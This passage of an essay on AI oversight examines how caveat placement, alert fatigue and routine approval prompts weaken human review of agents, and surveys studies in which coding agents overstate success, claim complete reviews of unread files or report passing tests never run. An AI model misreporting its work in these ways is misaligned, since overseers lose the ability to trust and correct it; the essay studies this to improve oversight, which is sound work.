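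The experiment made it almost certain that people reached the caveat, and they answered immediately afterwards. It also measured how confident the researchers seemed, not whether readers would act on the findings. An overseer might notice that an agent sounds cautious and still approve its work.

Bott and colleagues came closer to testing a decision by asking 29 journalism students to choose which press releases deserved a news story. Caveats had no significant effect on their choices. When explaining their decisions about releases with caveats, the students gave 17 reasons related to the caveats and 306 unrelated ones. This may not mean they ignored the caveats, because an uncertain finding can still be newsworthy. Uncertainty about a backup gives an overseer more reason to hesitate than these students had.

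### Before, during or after the claim

The best experiments on timing tested fact-checks. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 18 true and 18 false headlines to 2,683 people across two experiments. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and others saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the accuracy of the same headlines again, from 1 to 4, without tags.

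| When the tag appeared | Belief in false headlines, compared with no tag | Misclassified headlines, compared with no tag |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.04 (not significant) | +6.6% in one experiment, −5.7% in the other |
| During | −0.08 | −8.6% |
| After | −0.12 | −25.3% |

Tags shown after the headline worked best overall, but much of their advantage over tags shown with the headline came from true headlines. For false headlines, the difference could easily be due to chance. A caveat is more like a "false" tag than a "true" one, so the experiment supports putting a caveat with or after the claim it limits, but gives little reason to prefer putting it after.

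Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after a headline works as feedback. People have already formed a view of the headline, so they learn from finding out whether they were right. Someone who sees "false" first might ignore the headline and so fail to connect the two in memory. A caveat before the verdict could have the same problem if the overseer doesn't yet know what work it applies to.

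However, overseers usually have to decide straight away, whereas the experiment measured belief a week later. People who saw the tag after the headline gave their first rating before seeing it. A caveat that appears after someone clicks "approve" is also too late for that decision, though it might help them remember the disabled job a week later when they need a backup. Brashier and colleagues also expect the late tag's advantage to shrink when people scroll without judging what they read, because such readers have no clear first impression to correct.

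### Joining the caveat to the verdict or to a detail

Anyone who reads the whole verdict sentence will also read a caveat inside it, and if they copy the sentence to a colleague, the caveat goes with it. Whether people pass on caveats depends partly on whether the original text contains them. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories. The odds that a story contained a caveat were more than nine times higher if the press release had one, and journalists were no less likely to use releases with caveats. The study was correlational, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of research involved.

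The grammar of a caveat may also affect whether readers notice it. "The migration is complete, but one backup job is off" presents the caveat as new information, while "Although one backup job is off, the migration is complete" presents it as background the reader already knows. Bott and colleagues suspect that readers process caveats less deeply in the second form, but they didn't test this.

A hedge such as "the migration should be complete" also fits inside the verdict, but it doesn't identify the problem, so an overseer who is worried by it won't know what to check. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer AI answers, but didn't improve accuracy. The hedges seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

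A caveat is easier to understand when it sits beside the claim it limits, but in a long report few readers may read far enough to see it. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that cues spread through a long AI answer help people notice uncertainty, but people still have to work out which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them.

Detailed cues can even be counterproductive. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks of uncertainty on tokens (words or parts of words), on relations within an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. The researchers suggest that people may rely on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. The experiment varied how finely the AI marked its uncertainty, not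 the order of information, but an overseer could likewise rely on a report's careful local caveats instead of checking its claims.

An agent can also put the same caveat in two places, by naming the disabled backup job in the verdict sentence and explaining it later beside the backup details. This would add a sentence, but readers who stop early would still know about the problem.

### The last lines of a slide about Columbia

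A slide about the space shuttle Columbia is a well-known example of a buried caveat. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers assessed the possible damage while the crew was in orbit. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the engineers' slides, along with criticism by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide's title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, but a hurried reader could take the title to mean that the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles was probably less than predicted. The first points below the title included a reassuring one, that a model called Crater had overestimated damage in tests.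 There was a warning further down that foam could penetrate the tiles if it was large and fast enough.

The most important caveat was at the bottom. It described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database" and gave volumes of 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the test. By that estimate, the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, though a later estimate put it at about 400 times. Tufte proposed a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models", which would have put the caveat in the verdict.

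The caveat's position was only one of the slide's problems. The slide had six levels of headings and bullet points, and readers had to divide one volume by the other to see how large the gap was. It also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with very different meanings. Participants in Bott and colleagues' experiments took in caveats that came last, so the caveat's position at the end is unlikely to explain on its own why officials weren't alarmed.

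We can't tell from one disaster whether a better slide would have changed the outcome, because no comparable group of managers saw one. The Board also blamed NASA's culture, schedule pressure, limited resources and reliance on past success. Managers had become used to foam strikes and refused the engineers' request for images of the damage. The engineers' initial briefing took 40 minutes, but senior managers spent only three minutes on the subject in their meeting, so the layout of one slide may have had little influence there. Investigators also look for buried caveats after disasters, but nobody counts those on slides for flights that landed safely.

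### General disclaimers and specific caveats

The Columbia caveat gave the specific reason the test data might not apply. Many AI products instead attach a general disclaimer, such as "this may contain mistakes", to everything. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used the same disclaimer on all the AI advice in one of its conditions, to imitate chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper acknowledges that the disclaimer's effect might not last, and people tend to respond less to warnings they see repeatedly.

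Even a reader who pays full attention to a general disclaimer can't use it to tell good work from bad. Suppose that 10% of migrations have a serious fault. If every report carries the disclaimer, the probability of a fault is 10% before the overseer reads it and 10% afterwards. A specific caveat is different. Suppose that agents report a disabled backup job in 60% of faulty migrations and 5% of sound ones. An overseer who reads this caveat should raise their estimate to

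$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 57\%$$

If the report contains no such caveat, the estimate should fall to about 4%. An overseer who overlooks the caveat will therefore assume there is none and believe the risk is 4% when it is really 57%. If they had overlooked the general disclaimer instead, their estimate would have stayed at 10%, which is correct. Brashier and colleagues mention a similar danger with fact-checks, where tagging some stories as false may lead readers to assume that untagged stories are accurate.

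This reasoning implies that position matters more for specific caveats, but none of the experiments above varied position and specificity together. Bott and colleagues' results complicate this reasoning, because their general caveat had 72% of the effect of the specific one, which was also longer and included the general one. They also tested nonsense caveats, which introduced an irrelevant fact with a phrase such as "one caveat to the findings". These lowered the researchers' apparent confidence by 6.3 points.

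Readers can therefore become more cautious just because something sounds like a caveat. Putting a caveat in a better position might increase this caution whether the caveat is general or specific. But only a specific caveat can direct an overseer to the disabled backup job, so its position should matter more for finding faults. A direct test would put each kind of caveat first or last in reports on sound and faulty work, and count the faults people find.

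### Caveats that look like honesty

A disclaimer may also make people trust a text more. One of Todkar's participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox", but the evidence for it is comments from some participants. The paragraphs about AI actually received the lowest average trust of the three subjects, 3.84 out of 5, though finance was almost the same at 3.85.

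*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found the opposite effect on average. People who saw warnings about the risks of AI health information trusted the AI less, on every measure, than people who saw no warning. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their own decisions about whether to rely on the AI. These results are compatible with Todkar's comments, because a warning can lower average trust even if it reassures a few readers.

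A specific caveat may justify some extra trust. An agent that volunteers that it disabled a backup job is more likely to report its other mistakes, so the overseer has more reason to believe the rest of its report. A general warning such as "This may contain mistakes" provides no such evidence, because an agent that hid its mistakes could write the same sentence. But an agent can report only the problems it knows about, so it might be candid about the backup job and still have failed to check whether it copied every customer record.

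## What do repeated warnings and approval requests do to attention?

Most experiments on caveats show people only a few, on a single occasion. Someone who works with an agent every day may read dozens of final reports a week and answer hundreds of approval requests in one session. Hospitals and browser makers have dealt with warnings on that scale for years. The usual result is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each alert as they receive more of them, and end up dismissing most.

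### Why people stop responding

A dismissed alert looks the same in a computer's records whatever the reason for it, but different reasons call for different remedies.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that repeats without consequence. The brain recognises the signal and stops examining it, even if the signal is always right. A break from the signal or a change in its appearance should restore some of the response.

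Overload depends on how much a person has to deal with at once. A doctor with eight alerts and a complicated patient can't think properly about each one. Sending fewer alerts should reduce the overload, but changing their colour shouldn't.

People may also have learned that most of the warnings are false. Suppose a warning about backups is right 5 times in 100 and takes 5 minutes to check. Checking 100 warnings takes 500 minutes and finds 5 problems, or one per 100 minutes. If fixing a missed problem takes less than 100 minutes, ignoring the warnings is sensible, and the remedy is to make them more accurate.

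### Drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that interact with each other or that a patient is allergic to. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), reports that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The range dates from 2006 or earlier, since *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) quotes the same figures from a review published that year. There is little sign of improvement since then, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) still describes override rates above 90%.

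A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. The 2025 review mentions a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode only the insignificant alerts would have a 92% override rate and no errors. The difficulty is finding the four or so alerts that matter among the other 44.

Ancker and colleagues compared overload and habituation as explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further, and the clearest results come from the reminders.

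Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (ones the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year). The number of patients and visits made no difference. The number of reminders clinicians have to attend to in each visit therefore seems to matter more than their total workload.

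To look for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month they first appeared. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders are few and monthly averages would not show a response that faded within days. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

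Clinicians may have accepted few repeated reminders because they had already decided that the patient didn't need the test, which would be a good reason to override the reminder again. When they had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first.

Repeated alerts may not lose their effect if they are relevant enough. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts overall, and between 34% and 40% in every year from 2020 to 2024. They were evidently still distinguishing between cases, because they overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before and only 4% (calculated from the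 study's figures) when the patient hadn't.

Asking people whether they feel tired of alerts is a poor way to measure the problem. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported less fatigue from useless alerts, because they had stopped relying on them.

### Security warnings

Computer security research provides better evidence of habituation, because researchers have varied a warning's appearance while keeping its message the same. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a standard software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it blindly. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent.

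People don't ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites. For warnings about security certificates, which confirm a site's identity, they clicked through 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates may arise because Firefox remembered a user's exceptions and Chrome didn't. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would warn them twice and record a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would warn them ten times and record 90% for the same behavior.

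Response times are better evidence of attention. Chrome's most common certificate error accounted for 56% of these warnings, and about half of the clicks to continue came within 1.7 seconds. For an error that accounted for 18%, about half came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference to warning fatigue, but the common error appears on every visit to an affected site, so users may have expected it. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings, so if an approval request keeps the agent's reasons in a panel that has to be opened, overseers may rarely read them.

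Habituation can begin almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed, for example by turning red or jiggling. Attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it also fell over the week. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

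The same researchers also ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. At first the students rejected 87% of these apps. After three weeks of about five messages a day, students whose messages always looked the same rejected 55%, and students whose messages kept changing appearance rejected 76%.

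None of the apps did any harm, so the students could have learned that the warnings were false alarms. But the apps were harmless in both groups, so this learning can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. It might explain some of the 11-point fall among students who saw changing messages. The analysis covers only the risky apps, so it doesn't show whether changing messages made students better at telling risky apps from safe ones or just more willing to reject apps.

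### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accept 93% of these prompts, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were inattentive. If 5 in 1,000 prompts are unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves the other 995, or 99.5%, more than the real users did. The table compares four invented reviewers who each answer these 1,000 prompts.

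| Reviewer | Unsafe prompts approved | Sound prompts approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 5 | 995 of 995 | 99.5% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 0 of 5 | 930 of 995 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% at random | 4 or 5 of 5 | About 925 of 995 | 93% |
| Approves everything | 5 of 5 | 995 of 995 | 100% |

The overcautious reviewer stops every unsafe action and the random one stops almost none, but both approve 93% of prompts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which prompts were unsafe and calculate separate approval rates for unsafe and legitimate prompts. Ordinary use provides few unsafe prompts, so researchers might have to insert harmless test prompts that look unsafe. They would also need to record how long people looked at each prompt and whether they opened the script behind a command, and to follow the same people for weeks. People who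 answer faster over that time but still refuse the test prompts have become more efficient without becoming less careful.

Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

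Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly more careful with approvals. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Checking the code may not reveal what they approved, since an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace there. Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier use of agents might lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used them.

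Approval rates can also rise with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest, which the researchers interpret as a sign of habituation.

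However, better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on than one who asks for corrections. The agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The rise could therefore be habituation, a reasonable response to better work, or both.

### Automating the routine approvals

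One way to reduce fatigue is to stop asking about routine actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed-off area in which commands can do little damage, cuts the number of Claude Code prompts by 84%. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are for unsafe actions. If the sandbox cuts the total to 160 and those 5 remain, 1 prompt in 32 is for an unsafe action instead of 1 in 200. The overseer then has more reason and more time to read each prompt. But if the sandbox is badly configured, an unsafe action could run without a prompt.

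Anthropic's auto mode goes further and lets an AI classifier decide whether to allow riskier actions. In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully.

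The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on the test of overreaching actions. A human overseer usually reads the agent's explanation along with the request, and could be swayed by the same excuses.

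When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and the user hears about it only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This saves the user a lot of attention during the run, but makes them depend more on the final report to notice what the classifier missed.

Users can also automate approvals themselves, with less protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. A system that learned from a user's past approvals could learn the wrong thing, because those approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time.

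### When errors are rare

People can miss an error simply because errors are rare. Psychologists study this by asking people to search pictures for a target, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005, people missed about 30% of targets when only 1% of pictures contained one. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people typically find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that people need more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner.

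Needing more evidence before refusing a proposal is a shift in bias. Suppose an overseer refuses 80% of unsafe proposals and 20% of sound ones. If their sensitivity stays the same but they lean towards approval and refuse only 7% of sound proposals, they will refuse about 58% of unsafe ones. With 5 unsafe proposals in every 1,000, they would approve about 93% of all proposals.

When errors are this rare, some shift towards approval is reasonable, but not for an action that might delete the company's only backup.

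The order of information in a report matters more when overseers stop reading sooner. Suppose an overseer starts with a 90% chance of reading on after each paragraph, and 50 reports without a problem lower that to 70%. The chance of reaching a caveat in paragraph 4 falls from 73% to 34%. The overseer would still reach a caveat in the first sentence, but could give it too little thought.

*Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* (Celani and Guevara Pinto, 2024) describes earlier research in which telling people about the low-prevalence effect didn't eliminate it. Changing the question people answer may work better. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 people each, in which the effect shrank dramatically when people had to pick the item most similar to a target every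 time, whether or not a target was present.

An interface could similarly ask overseers which step in a report would do the most damage if it were a mistake. In the migration report, many would pick the disabled backup job. This question is harder to answer out of habit than "Is anything wrong?", which has the same answer in almost every report. But judging a command's risk takes more knowledge than comparing shapes in a picture, so the strategy may not work as well for agents' reports.

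### A caveat in the same place every time

A fixed order saves time, as it did for doctors reading clinical notes, but readers may stop noticing a caveat that has the same position and wording in every report. Vance and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of this problem. In a 2013 experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog repeatedly and then changed its text, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2007 study, people in risky situations ignored a security warning less often when its buttons changed position at random.

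Approval requests tend to have a fixed layout around a changing command, so they could have the same problem as the 2013 dialog. New content alone may not restore attention. In the app-store experiment, the permissions varied from one message to the next, but students who always saw the same design still accepted 45% of the risky apps by the end.

Shuffling the parts of every report would lose the time that a fixed order saves, and it may be unnecessary. The changes that helped in Vance and colleagues' experiments included colours, symbols and animation, which an interface can vary without moving any text. But if an interface sometimes turns a caveat red at random, just for novelty, red becomes a less useful sign of danger.

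A more informative option is to match a caveat's appearance to its seriousness. Hospitals similarly divide alerts into levels. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory-level alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The levels also differ in the problems they cover and presumably in how easily a doctor can bypass them, so appearance alone can't explain these results. Still, the figure for reminders suggests that labelling a caveat as minor can be almost as bad as leaving it out. If an agent wrongly classed the disabled backup job as a reminder, the reader could miss it even at the top of the report.

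The case for removing repetition is stronger than the case for changing the layout. If every report includes "Please check your backups", the overseer learns to skip that sentence, and may then also skip "Please check your backups: one job is off". A fixed caveats section could instead name the specific problem when there is one and contain only the word "none" otherwise, so that a real warning would look different.

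Even then, fifty reports in a row with "none" might teach people to skip the section. To find out, researchers could give overseers reports with either fixed or varying layouts for several weeks and include an occasional serious caveat. They could then measure how many people notice the caveat and how much longer the varying reports take to read.

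## What do agents' own reports include and leave out?

A caveats section that reads "none" is reassuring only if the agent would have reported a problem had there been one. Reordering a report can't restore a caveat the agent left out, so whether an overseer uses a caveat also depends on how likely the agent is to write it.

In the earlier example, moving the sentence about the backup job to the top raised the share of overseers who used it from 16% to 32%. If the agent writes that sentence in only one run out of five, the same move raises the share from about 3% to about 6%. Getting the agent to write the sentence every time, without moving it, would raise the share from 3% to 16%.

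### How many actions a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their logs. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, they measured omission:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions that some claim in the report refers to}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

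Suppose the database migration took 50 actions. The agent claims in its report that it copied the tables, switched the application over, ran the tests and disabled a backup job, and that the migration is complete. If the first four claims each match one action and the last matches none, omission is 1 − 4/50, or 0.92.

In the real sessions, reports left out 90.6% of the actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

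The measure exaggerates how much is missing, because it matches each claim to at most one action. "I copied the tables" counts as covering one action even if the agent ran 20 copy commands. Four claims can therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%, however informative they are. Average coverage is higher because some sessions were short.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave an AI model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. The lists averaged 0.20 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how accurate a list is with how complete it is. But a list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only 0.13, so this result also largely reflects how short the reports are.

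A report can have high omission and still be good. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so it would save the overseer no reading. A report on the migration that mentions three of the 60 actions, including the disabled backup job, has an omission of 95%, but it is much better than a report with an omission of 50% that lists 30 opened files and leaves out the backup job.

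An omission matters when the action left out is one of the few that an overseer would want to know about. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 (0.3%) looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder. The omission measure gives such a command the same weight as opening a file. The share of those 1,148 commands that the reports mentioned would be more useful.

Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an overseer can't treat omissions as a warning sign either.

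### When the agent departs from its plan

Many agents state a plan before they start, and the overseer may have read it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports drift back towards that plan when the agent has done something else. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

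$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here $|P|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. $LCS$ is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing for gaps. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

For example, suppose an agent plans to read the settings, edit the migration script and run it. Instead, it reads the settings and another file, then runs the script twice without editing it. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the agent reports "I updated the script and ran it", both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For an accurate report, "I read the settings and ran the script", repair would be 0.

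Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. The median repair score was exactly 0, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the score rose as agents diverged from their plans, and was about 0.77 higher when an agent abandoned its plan completely than when it followed the plan completely. To an overseer who has approved a plan, a report that resembles it will look like confirmation, but this result suggests that the resemblance is least trustworthy when the agent has departed from the plan.

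Part of this relationship could come from the measures themselves, because both depend on the log. A log made up almost entirely of file reads will match most plans and reports badly, which raises both scores. The result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but length doesn't capture variety, and a long log can still have little of it. The measures also can't show why a report drifts or whether its verdict is wrong.

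### Claims about work that didn't happen

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. They used an AI model to judge whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35.3%. When the researchers checked 99 of its judgements by hand, they agreed with only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model had accepted 66 of the 99 claims, while the researchers accepted only 36. They therefore reported the 35.3% but drew no conclusions from it.

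The model was too lenient with some of the rejected claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project when it had only checked their status.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of claim that is easier to check. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and to report how they had scoped the review. A program then checked the log for whether the agent had read anything from each file. One line that appeared in no other file was enough to count. The files always fit within the model's context window.

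Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. An AI judge, which received the program's list of unread files, classified what the agents had written about their coverage. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, to see what the agents missed:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of planted defects it didn't report |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32% |
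| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 77% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it hides the gap or claims there is none. By this definition, 80.4% of reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 152 reports disclosed the gap, so moving the caveat to the first sentence would leave the other four fifths just as misleading.

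The agents' closing messages may have contained fewer than the 152 caveats counted. The judge read each message together with any longer report that the agent had saved as a file, so some caveats may have been only in the file.

The candid agents missed the most defects, partly because many of their reviews were of mathematical proofs, where the defects were hardest to detect. But their users knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

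These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately used large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

### Accurate details under a wrong verdict

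Evidence from ordinary work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). To study the kinds of error, they collected separate cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong. They classified 339 such claims, some in more than one category:

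| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed a build and reported that all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
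| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version |

In one case of overstated success, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request that the user cared about hadn't changed. The case shows that a list of real achievements can support a false verdict. Yang and colleagues quote only the word "Done", not the rest of the message, so we can't tell whether the agent put its verdict first.

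Reports seem to go wrong most often in their verdicts, though this sample may exaggerate the pattern because users are especially likely to notice when supposedly finished work fails. If the pattern holds more widely, a report that opens with its verdict puts its least reliable claim where readers see it first.

The agent in these cases may not have known about the problem. It may have believed that it had pushed to the right place. Telling such an agent to put caveats first wouldn't help, because it had no caveat to report. A narrower verdict, limited to what the agent had checked, would help more. In another case, an agent tested a plugin on its own with simulated services and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the result of the limited test and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

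Users complain about such reports too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 10.3% of them, an agent had misreported what it did. This figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions, since people post about failures they notice and find worth describing. When 73 experienced users rated scenarios based on the posts, they generally considered the more serious kinds of failure harder to notice. They rated misreported actions both serious and hard to notice.

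### Do instructions make agents mention bad news?

The developer guides that recommend opening with the outcome also ask agents to report failures plainly. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to describe the scope of its review, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Because every agent got this request, the experiment can't show whether it helped. Even fewer agents might have disclosed the unread files without it.

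According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), in two tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

An agent writing its report may overlook something it didn't do, such as reading a file, more easily than something it ran into, such as a missing file. That could explain why an instruction works better for obstacles than for coverage, but the two tests also differ in their models and tasks. OpenAI's result concerns only whether the agent mentions the obstacle, so it isn't evidence for putting the obstacle in any particular position.

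Strict instructions can also make reports less useful. An agent that has to mention every possible problem may list so many trivial ones that the user misses the serious ones, and an agent that has to avoid false claims may claim less. Yang and colleagues describe a report in which the agent said it had added an explanatory tooltip in seven places in a program, when it had added only six. A good correction would keep those six and name the missing one. Deleting the whole claim would also make the report accurate, but the user would lose useful information.

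### What training could reward

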